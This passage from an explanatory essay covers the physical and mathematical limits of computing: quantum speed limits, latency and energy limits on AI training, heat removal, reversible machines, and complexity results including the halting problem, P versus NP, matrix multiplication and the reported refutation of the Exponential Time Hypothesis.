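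| One kilogram as | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Light filling one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Reading the answer would require decoding the radiation it gave off, which works only if the radiation preserves information about what went in. Lloyd says we can't know whether these limits are reachable, even in principle, without a theory of quantum gravity, which does not yet exist. The limits in the row for ordinary matter are much better established, although nobody has a design for that machine either.

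### More operations than the energy seems to allow

The quantum speed limits restrict how often a system can change into a fully distinguishable state. To get a limit on computing, Lloyd assumes that every logical operation is such a change. This is reasonable for an ordinary gate, because a bit that has gone from 0 to 1 must be distinguishable from one that has not. But Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a whole calculation can use far fewer distinguishable states than operations.

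Jordan's machine has some qubits for the data and a row of others as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit is a 1, and its position records how many gates the machine has applied. Fixed forces between the qubits move the 1 along the row and apply the matching gate to the data at each position. In quantum mechanics the 1 can be spread over many positions at once, as a wave, and he makes the wave about as wide as the calculation is long. The wave starts in a stretch of the row where the gates do nothing, moves through the G gates of the calculation, and ends in another idle stretch, by which time the data qubits hold the answer.

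Moving such a wide wave by one position hardly changes it. The machine reaches a fully distinguishable state only when the wave has moved by about its own width, so it passes through roughly three such states in all, however large G is. The whole calculation takes about as long as the minimum time for flipping one bit at the same energy, so the number of gates per second for each joule grows in proportion to G, with no upper limit. (Jordan prints the Margolus–Levitin limit as h/2E instead of h/4E, but the factor of two makes no difference here.) The gates stay in order, even though the timing of each one is very uncertain, because the 1 can only move to a neighbouring position. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end has at least an 88% chance of finding that all G gates have been applied.

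A simpler counterexample needs only one qubit. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, considers a long string of 0s and 1s and the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. The task is to name a value, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder. An ordinary computer would keep a running count in memory, and each update would flip at least one bit. Sinitsyn instead turns the qubit by 1/(2n) of a full circle for every 1 and measures it once at the end. Remainders of 0 and n leave the qubit pointing in opposite directions, so the measurement can always rule one of them out. Each turn is 1/n the size of a flip and can take 1/n of the time at the same energy. The problem is contrived, and small errors in the angle add up over a long string, but the example shows that an operation need not be a flip.

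Energy alone therefore does not limit the speed of computing. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second still limits how often a kilogram can change into a fully distinguishable state, so it also limits any machine that completes each step before starting the next.

If the forces between Jordan's qubits have a fixed strength, a longer calculation needs less energy but does not run at more gates per second. To get more gates per second from the same energy, the forces must become stronger as G grows. Jordan does not conclude that unlimited speed is possible, and he leaves open whether some other design could avoid the need for stronger forces. He also leaves open whether a machine with so little energy could withstand noise and imperfect construction.

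Jordan suggests that a real limit needs two more assumptions: a maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed. A gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits then takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. If the qubits are atoms 0.2 nanometres apart and signals travel at the speed of light, that time is 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A kilogram with 10²⁵ such qubits, working in pairs, could apply at most about 7 × 10⁴² gates per second. This is several hundred times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and it holds however the machine uses its energy. Jordan doubts that taking the maximum density from the Bekenstein bound would give a valid limit for all kinds of matter, because where gravity and quantum effects are both strong, it may not be clear what it means for two qubits to be neighbours.

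## Signal delay, heat removal and power supply in large computers

A signal can pass between neighbouring atoms in less than 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but a large computer also has to send signals between parts metres or kilometres apart. At 1.83 gigahertz, a typical clock speed for an AI processor, one clock cycle lasts 0.55 nanoseconds, in which light travels 16 centimetres. Light takes about 610 cycles to cross a hall 100 metres long, or about 900 in optical fibre, where it is a third slower. Processors at opposite ends of the hall therefore cannot act in step, and one that needs an answer from the other has to wait well over a thousand cycles. A faster clock increases the number of cycles spent waiting but does not shorten the wait.

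How much signal delay matters depends on the task. A search of a million documents for a name can be split into a million separate jobs, so the processors need to communicate only at the start and the end. Other tasks must be done in sequence, such as calculating a series in which each number depends on the one before. A second processor cannot start the next number until the first has finished.

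Most large jobs contain both kinds of work. Let s be the share of a job's running time, on one processor, that has to go in sequence. Amdahl's law gives the greatest speed-up from N processors:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and one of those hours is sequential. With 100 processors it takes 1 + 99/100 = 1.99 hours, about 50 times faster. With 10,000 it takes 1.01 hours, about 99 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. Amdahl's law, used here, leaves out the time that processors spend communicating, so real machines do worse. It also applies only to a job of fixed size. As many jobs get larger, the parallel part grows faster than the sequential part, so big computers are better at solving bigger problems than at solving the same problem sooner.

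### The latency wall in AI training

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by matrices, which are large grids of numbers called parameters. In training, a batch of text passes up through the layers and corrections pass back down. The computer then adjusts the parameters and starts the next batch. Thousands of processors can share a batch, or even a single multiplication, but the layers have to run in order, and so do the batches.

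In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much training these two sequences allow in three months. They assume a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two multiplications going forward through the model and two going back, so a batch needs 400 in a row. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time an NVIDIA A100 processor took to finish even a tiny multiplication, and the rest allows for messages between processors.

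A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months have room for 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens per batch (a token is a word or part of one), the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A standard rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is

6 × (4.4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

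Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. Adding processors does not raise it, but halving the delay makes the largest possible training run four times as large, because it allows twice as many batches, and so twice as much text and a model twice as large.

The speed of light accounts for little of the delay. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, much further than the length of a typical data centre. Most of the delay comes from starting operations and passing messages through network equipment, so the latency wall depends on the hardware used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think hardware similar to today's could cut the delay by a factor of about ten at most, which would raise the wall a hundredfold. Light would then travel only 270 metres per step, and the size of the building would start to matter.

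Well before the wall, processors would spend more of their time waiting for data. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only 3n² numbers, so smaller matrices need more data per multiplication. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so matrices of 8-bit numbers need about 900 rows to keep it busy. Dividing a job among more processors gives each a smaller piece. In the analysis, efficiency with H100s starts to drop at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Past that point, extra processors speed up the work by less and less, until at the wall they don't help at all.

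The least certain assumption concerns batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate correction, but beyond a critical size the extra accuracy is hardly worth having. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows as the sixth root of the computing used. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root, and with their figure efficiency would not fall until 3 × 10³³ FLOP. That would raise the limit by five orders of magnitude, compared with two from faster connections, so how models learn seems to matter more here than signal speed.

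The largest training run in 2024 used about a hundredth of 10²⁸ FLOP, and at the growth rate of the time, runs would have reached 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. Data centers for such runs are now in development. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected total capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of 540 megawatts each. With the 16-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin site, a site of average capacity could do 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at peak rates. NVIDIA's fastest links also now join 72 processors instead of eight, which should keep larger runs efficient.

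Electricity supply would run short before a computation reached the wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the same efficiency, a run of that size would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), so a three-month run would need about half of the world's supply during those months.

A trained model also writes in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. With 200 multiplications per token at 9 microseconds each, it can add about 560 tokens a second to an answer, so a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes half an hour. A smaller model can save some of this time by drafting several tokens for the large one to check together. Adding processors mostly increases the number of answers that can be written at the same time.

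### Heat leaves through the surface

Packing processors closer together shortens signal delays but makes cooling harder. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and projects a further fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator would then produce as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

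The difficulty grows with size because a machine makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose a sphere of radius R makes q watts per cubic metre, and its cooling system can carry at most φ watts through each square metre of surface. The sphere stays cool only if

(4/3)πR³ × q ≤ 4πR² × φ, or R ≤ 3φ/q.

A spherical computer that produces one kilowatt of heat per litre and is cooled at 100 kilowatts per square metre of surface can run at full power only if its radius is at most 30 centimetres. A sphere with ten times that radius would produce 113 megawatts of heat at full power but could lose only 11, so nine tenths of it would have to stay idle.

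Fins and internal pipes raise φ but do not change the rule, since the coolant still has to enter and leave through the outside. Data centres avoid the problem by spreading out. In a building of fixed height, the roof area grows in proportion to the floor area, but distances grow too. A million racks, each a metre wide, would fit in a cube 100 metres across. In a single layer they would extend for a kilometre, and signals between the far ends would take ten times as long.

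### Scaling for ordinary and reversible machines

Hannah Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) compares how much computing different kinds of machine can do as they grow. An ordinary computer erases a certain amount of information in each operation, so the heat it produces is proportional to its total rate of computing. Because that heat must leave through the machine's surface, the rate can grow only as fast as the surface area, which is proportional to R² for a machine of radius R.

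In a reversible machine, as in adiabatic chips, the heat that each part gives off per second is proportional to the square of its speed. If a machine already at its cooling limit is made 100 times larger in every dimension, it has a million times as many parts but only 10,000 times the surface area. Each part can then give off only a hundredth as much heat, so it must run at a tenth of its old speed, and the whole machine does 100,000 times as much work per second. In general, the total rate grows as the square root of the product of surface area and volume, or as R^(5/2) for a machine of radius R.

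| Kind of machine | Total rate grows as | Gain from 100 times the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R² | 10,000 |
| Reversible, at any real temperature | R^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Reversible, with no heat at all | R³ | 1,000,000 |

The last row is harder to attain than it looks. Reversible logic has no minimum heat, but correcting its errors means discarding information, which releases heat. In the 1980s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls that would run on its initial push alone. Charles Bennett calculated that the gravitational effects of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would disturb the balls' paths enough to randomise them within a few hundred collisions.

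Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, gives a general proof that a computer in thermal contact with its surroundings cannot exceed the limit in the middle row. Within that limit, a machine could put its whole rate into one fast sequence, instead of dividing it among many slow parts, if it suppressed errors using the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a quantum system often enough can almost stop it from changing. Earley thinks this is probably impractical, because the machine would have to check its entire state in one measurement or isolate its parts from each other's heat.

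Reversible machines therefore gain most on parallel work. The gain from size alone is modest, a factor of ten for a machine 100 times wider, and in silicon, leakage from slow circuits could cancel that gain.

Gravity becomes a constraint only at enormous sizes. A ball with the density of water would be a black hole at a radius of about 400 million kilometres. Beyond such sizes a machine has to be a hollow shell, and Earley finds that its computing rate eventually grows only in proportion to its radius R, whether or not it is reversible.

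### Power from the grid, the planet and the Sun

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 1.7% of the world's total. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November outlook raises this to roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies. In its April analysis, the IEA said faster growth was less likely in the near term because of shortages of grid connections, memory chips and gas turbines, none of which is a physical limit.

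The physical limits on power supply are much higher. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. Multiplying this by the area of the Earth's disc gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for the whole planet. Multiplying it by the area of a sphere whose radius is that distance gives the Sun's entire output.

| Source or use | Average power (watts) | Multiple of data centres' use in 2025 |
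|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Data centres, 2030 (IEA projection) | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2 |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 59 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

A civilisation that stayed on the Earth would run into a heat limit before it used as much power as the planet gets from the Sun. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Power from coal, gas, uranium or fusion adds that heat to what the planet already absorbs from sunlight, and so does solar power beamed down from space. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and has to radiate the same amount back to space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a 1% rise in power takes only a 0.25% rise in temperature:

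warming ≈ (T/4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight).

Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin. Extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would therefore warm it by about 0.64 degrees, and 10% by about 6 degrees. Extra water vapour and melting ice would amplify this warming, probably two or three times.

Waste heat from all human energy use today, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, adds only a hundredth of a degree of warming. The carbon dioxide from power stations is a much bigger problem than their heat. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of American data centres' electricity by 2030. But carbon-free power would not remove the heat limit. To keep warming from waste heat to one degree, with an amplification of 2.5, total power use must stay below about 8 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is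 14,000 times what data centres used in 2025 and less than 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

This limit mostly does not apply to solar panels on the ground, because the ground would have turned the same sunlight into heat anyway. The panels add some heat where they are darker than the surface they cover. Computers in orbit would not warm the Earth, but they can lose heat only by radiating it. At 300 kelvin a surface radiates 460 watts per square metre, so a 100-megawatt computer needs 0.22 square kilometres of radiator, or half that if both sides face cold space.

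Using the Sun's whole output would require a swarm of collectors and computers surrounding the Sun. To give off all that heat at 300 kelvin, the swarm's outer surface would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A signal would then take almost half an hour to cross the swarm, so it could run vast numbers of separate jobs but would be very slow at any job that repeatedly needed results from the far side.

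### Forethought's estimate of the total headroom

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, combines limits like these into a single estimate. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were additional hardware, and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

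| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | AI training could become as efficient as human learning, then go further |
| Chip technology | 6 | From about 10¹³ FLOP per joule today to the Landauer limit, at ten erasures per FLOP |
| Chip production, on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy from solar power |
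| Chip production, with all solar output | 14 | A further billionfold from collectors in space |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with the Sun's whole output. The figure for chips agrees with the Rubin site's 2.5-million-fold headroom, and both depend equally on the assumed number of erasures per operation.

Software is the largest item in the total for Earth and has the weakest basis. Forethought started from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. This matches 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Using either end of that range would change the estimate by two orders of magnitude. Forethought then assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6, which had not yet been released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and be as useful per FLOP as a brain, which leaves a gap of five orders of magnitude. OpenAI has since released GPT-6,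 and 10²⁹ FLOP looks far too high. Training with that much 16-bit computation in three months would take about 8 gigawatts at the Rubin site's efficiency, as much as 15 average AI factories. If the true figure was nearer 10²⁷, the gap is three orders of magnitude and the total for software is about ten.

The rest of the software figure, between four and ten orders of magnitude, is a judgement about how far improved data and algorithms could surpass the brain. Human learning shows that efficient learning is possible, but there is no comparable evidence for the additional orders. No known law of physics limits them either, so calling this part of the estimate a "physical limit" is misleading.

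If the factor of 3,000 applies to the world's electricity, it means about 10¹⁶ watts. To supply that, solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight falling on them would have to cover about half of the planet, oceans included. If the factor applies to all energy use, even covering the whole planet would not be enough. In the first case, AI alone would use 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, and generating that much from fusion would exceed the one-degree heat limit. Forethought's figure for space, 14 orders of magnitude, is more conservative. AI chips used perhaps 10 gigawatts in 2025, and the Sun's output is more than 16 orders of magnitude above that. How soon anyone could build the collectors depends on how fast self-copying factories could multiply.

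Adding up the orders of magnitude also assumes that each kind of progress remains useful however far the others go. Better chips and Earth-based production together would multiply today's AI hardware by 10¹¹, enough for more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP in three months, which is over 500 million times the latency wall. Even in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most favourable case, where the wall is at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, a single training run could not use even a thousandth of the hardware. New training methods might remove the wall, but Forethought has already counted better methods under software. Without them, most of the new hardware could only train or run more models in parallel.

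## Mathematical limits that more energy does not remove

Computers powered by the Sun's whole output would have about 7 × 10¹⁵ times the power that data centres used in 2025. If a search takes twice as long with each extra bit in the problem, that much power would let it handle only about 53 more bits. Some other problems cannot be solved by any program, however much power is available.

### The halting problem

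Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, in every case, whether a program will stop. Suppose that such a program, H, exists. It takes the text of any program and an input, and outputs "stops" or "runs for ever", always correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

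Particular cases of the halting problem can still be solved, though they may be very hard. A short program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. That program never stops, but proving this took mathematicians more than 350 years.

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is limited. A machine with b bits of memory and no outside input has 2ᵇ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop for ever. Running it for that long would therefore settle whether it stops. But for a machine with one kilobyte of memory, 2ᵇ is about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and solving the problem in general would take far too much computation to be practical.

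### P and NP

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in a polynomial number of steps. Every problem in P is also in NP.

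The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables. Each clause has up to three parts, as in "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Checking one choice is quick, but 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, choices, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. At the same speed, and ignoring smaller factors, it would need about 25,000 years. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.31, which would cut the time to nine minutes.

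In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a computer can translate any NP problem into a satisfiability problem in a polynomial number of steps. A polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most experts think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for the belief: many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a fast algorithm would solve all of NP. It rightly gives the second more weight. The conjecture that 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) takes about n² steps had much weaker support, since only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to it.

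Mathematicians have proved that some solvable problems need exponential time, such as deciding who wins from a given position in a version of chess on an n × n board. No one has proved this for any NP problem. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026 brought mathematicians closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of an n × n matrix, but the new proofs show that it is not enough for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking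 wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded this problem as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the 1970s. The result is still well short of P ≠ NP, because the proofs cover only methods built from arithmetic operations, and the minimum number of operations they establish is less than exponential.

### Searching 2²⁵⁶ keys

Many ciphers use a secret key of 256 bits, which has 2²⁵⁶ or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. Suppose a machine at 300 kelvin counts through them all and erases one bit for each. By the Landauer limit it must give off at least

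(1.16 × 10⁷⁷) × (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun would take about 3 × 10²² years to produce this much energy, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to machines that try keys one by one and erase a bit each time.

A machine can count through keys without erasing information, because subtracting one from the counter restores its old value. It can also test each key reversibly by Bennett's method, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for the search that grows with the number of keys.

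Such a machine would still take too long. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each test takes 10,000 operations, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that rate per kilogram, would need about 600 million years to try every key.

Quantum search reduces the number of steps. In 1996 Lov Grover found an algorithm that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the keys, each with an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance that a measurement gives that key. Every step of the algorithm does two things:

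1. It reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude. The computer can do this without knowing the key, because it can test all the keys in the combination with one run of the cipher.
2. It replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus that amplitude.

With four keys, every amplitude starts at ½. After the sign change, the right key has amplitude −½, the others have ½, and the average is ¼. The second operation turns −½ into 1 and each ½ into 0, so a measurement after one step is certain to give the right key. With more keys, each step adds a smaller amount. For 2²⁵⁶ keys, the right key's amplitude starts at 2⁻¹²⁸ and at first grows by about twice that per step. The search takes about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps, or roughly 2¹²⁸.

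If each of these steps erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the minimum heat would be 7.7 × 10¹⁷ joules, which is less than three days of the world's electricity use. This is 39 orders of magnitude lower than the minimum the same physical law gives for the other method, so a bound on the energy one method needs is not a bound on the energy needed to solve the problem.

The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, so at one step per nanosecond, 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps take 8.5 × 10²¹ years. A million ordinary computers sharing a search finish a million times sooner, but a million quantum computers running Grover's algorithm finish only a thousand times sooner, because searching a millionth of the keys still takes a thousandth of the steps. Finishing within a year would require about 7 × 10⁴³ quantum computers. Aaronson warns in the heading of his blog that quantum computers do not solve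 hard problems instantly by trying every answer in parallel, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm that only tests keys can do substantially better than Grover's.

An attacker who found a weakness in the cipher would not need to test keys blindly. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic of large numbers to factor them in a polynomial number of steps, and it would break ciphers that rely on factoring being hard. No comparable shortcut is known for the best 256-bit ciphers, though no one has proved that none exists. Anyone with a message and its encrypted form can check a proposed key quickly, so finding the key is an NP problem. A proof that the work of finding it must grow faster than any polynomial in the key's length would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

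### Faster multiplication and a proved floor

Experts have often been wrong about how much work a problem needs. Around 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the method taught at school does. Within a week of hearing this, his student Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that takes about n^1.585. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced this to n log n, which researchers widely believed to be the best possible. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps, but it does not show how much further the number of steps could fall.

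The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices uses n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be divided into quarters, and those quarters divided again, so that his method applies at every level and the total falls to about n^2.81. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

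| Method or bound | Power of n | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| Value many expected | 2 | 10⁸ |

The October result was an improved algorithm with an exponent of 9/4, or as close to 9/4 as desired. Shpilka (2026) gives a human-written account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, three other mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, then showed that this kind of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4. Like the energy figure for counting keys, that limit applied only to a particular method, so a different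 approach might still have reached 2.

OpenAI's second paper, released on 24 November, proves that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof is by contradiction. A faster algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, rather than the hoped-for 2.

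This floor applies only to methods that compute the exact product of any two matrices by arithmetic on their entries. An engineer who needs only an approximate product, or whose matrices are mostly zeros, can use fewer operations. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, because the exponent describes growth for very large matrices, not running time on actual machines.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

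In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Under ETH, better algorithms may lower the base from 2 to 1.6 or 1.3, but they cannot bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis to derive limits on other problems.

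ETH is false. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions "candidate refutations" of it, but the word "candidate" is now out of date. OpenAI announced its disproof on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic soon published another. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disproof came with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof developed with help from ChatGPT, as John Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

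Both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows as

n × log log n / √(log n).

This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is barely enough to refute ETH. Even if its constant factor were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000 instead of a million.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the saving grows so slowly. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables in which every pair of tables shares some bits. It rewrites the network as a sum of simpler ones, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each repetition cuts the exponent by a factor of √2 but requires squaring the number of tables. Halving the exponent takes two repetitions, so a network of a million tables would have to grow to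 10²⁴ tables.

As a result, neither algorithm is any use on a real computer. In the case most favourable to Anthropic's algorithm, where a formula has as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improved version overtakes the best older methods only beyond about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Better constants would not be enough to make Anthropic's approach practical. Majdoddin proves that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm of the same type can offer any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

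The theoretical gain is also limited to some NP problems. It covers some well-known ones, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked, but not the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must form a single connected network. A natural translation uses about n log n variables for a network of n points. Replacing n with n log n in the formula gives an exponent larger than n, which makes the method slower than trying every set of points.

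*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which still implies most of the limits derived from ETH in a slightly weaker form. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this, since their exponent exceeds every such power of n once n is large enough. One example of a weaker limit is for the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of n towns once, on a map whose roads never cross. ETH implied that the exponent in the number of steps must grow at least as fast as √n, and the older hypothesis still implies that it must grow faster than n^0.49.

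But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved. People believed ETH partly because decades of work had produced no counterexample, and this kind of evidence has turned out to be weaker than it looked. This may also weaken the case for P ≠ NP somewhat without making it doubtful, because P ≠ NP is compatible with a much wider range of algorithms, including both of the new ones.

### Hard problems with easy cases

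P, NP and ETH all concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs, and those may not be the inputs that anyone needs to solve.

Testing a circuit with 309 on-off inputs in every combination would take 2³⁰⁹, or about 10⁹³, tests, more than Bremermann's Earth-mass computer could have done in the age of the planet. Chip makers nevertheless verify circuits with many more inputs. They turn the question of whether a circuit can ever give a wrong answer into a satisfiability problem and give it to a program called a SAT solver. When the solver finds that a few values lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out every combination containing them, which can remove an enormous number of cases at once. Engineers design circuits in regular, understandable pieces, and solvers often handle the resulting formulas even when they have millions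 of variables, but they can fail on a carefully constructed formula with a few hundred.

For the travelling salesman problem, the best guaranteed limit on running time is about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

An approximate answer is often enough. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the best one. Approximate answers can also be easy to find. If every 3-SAT clause has three different variables, each clause fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, without any search.

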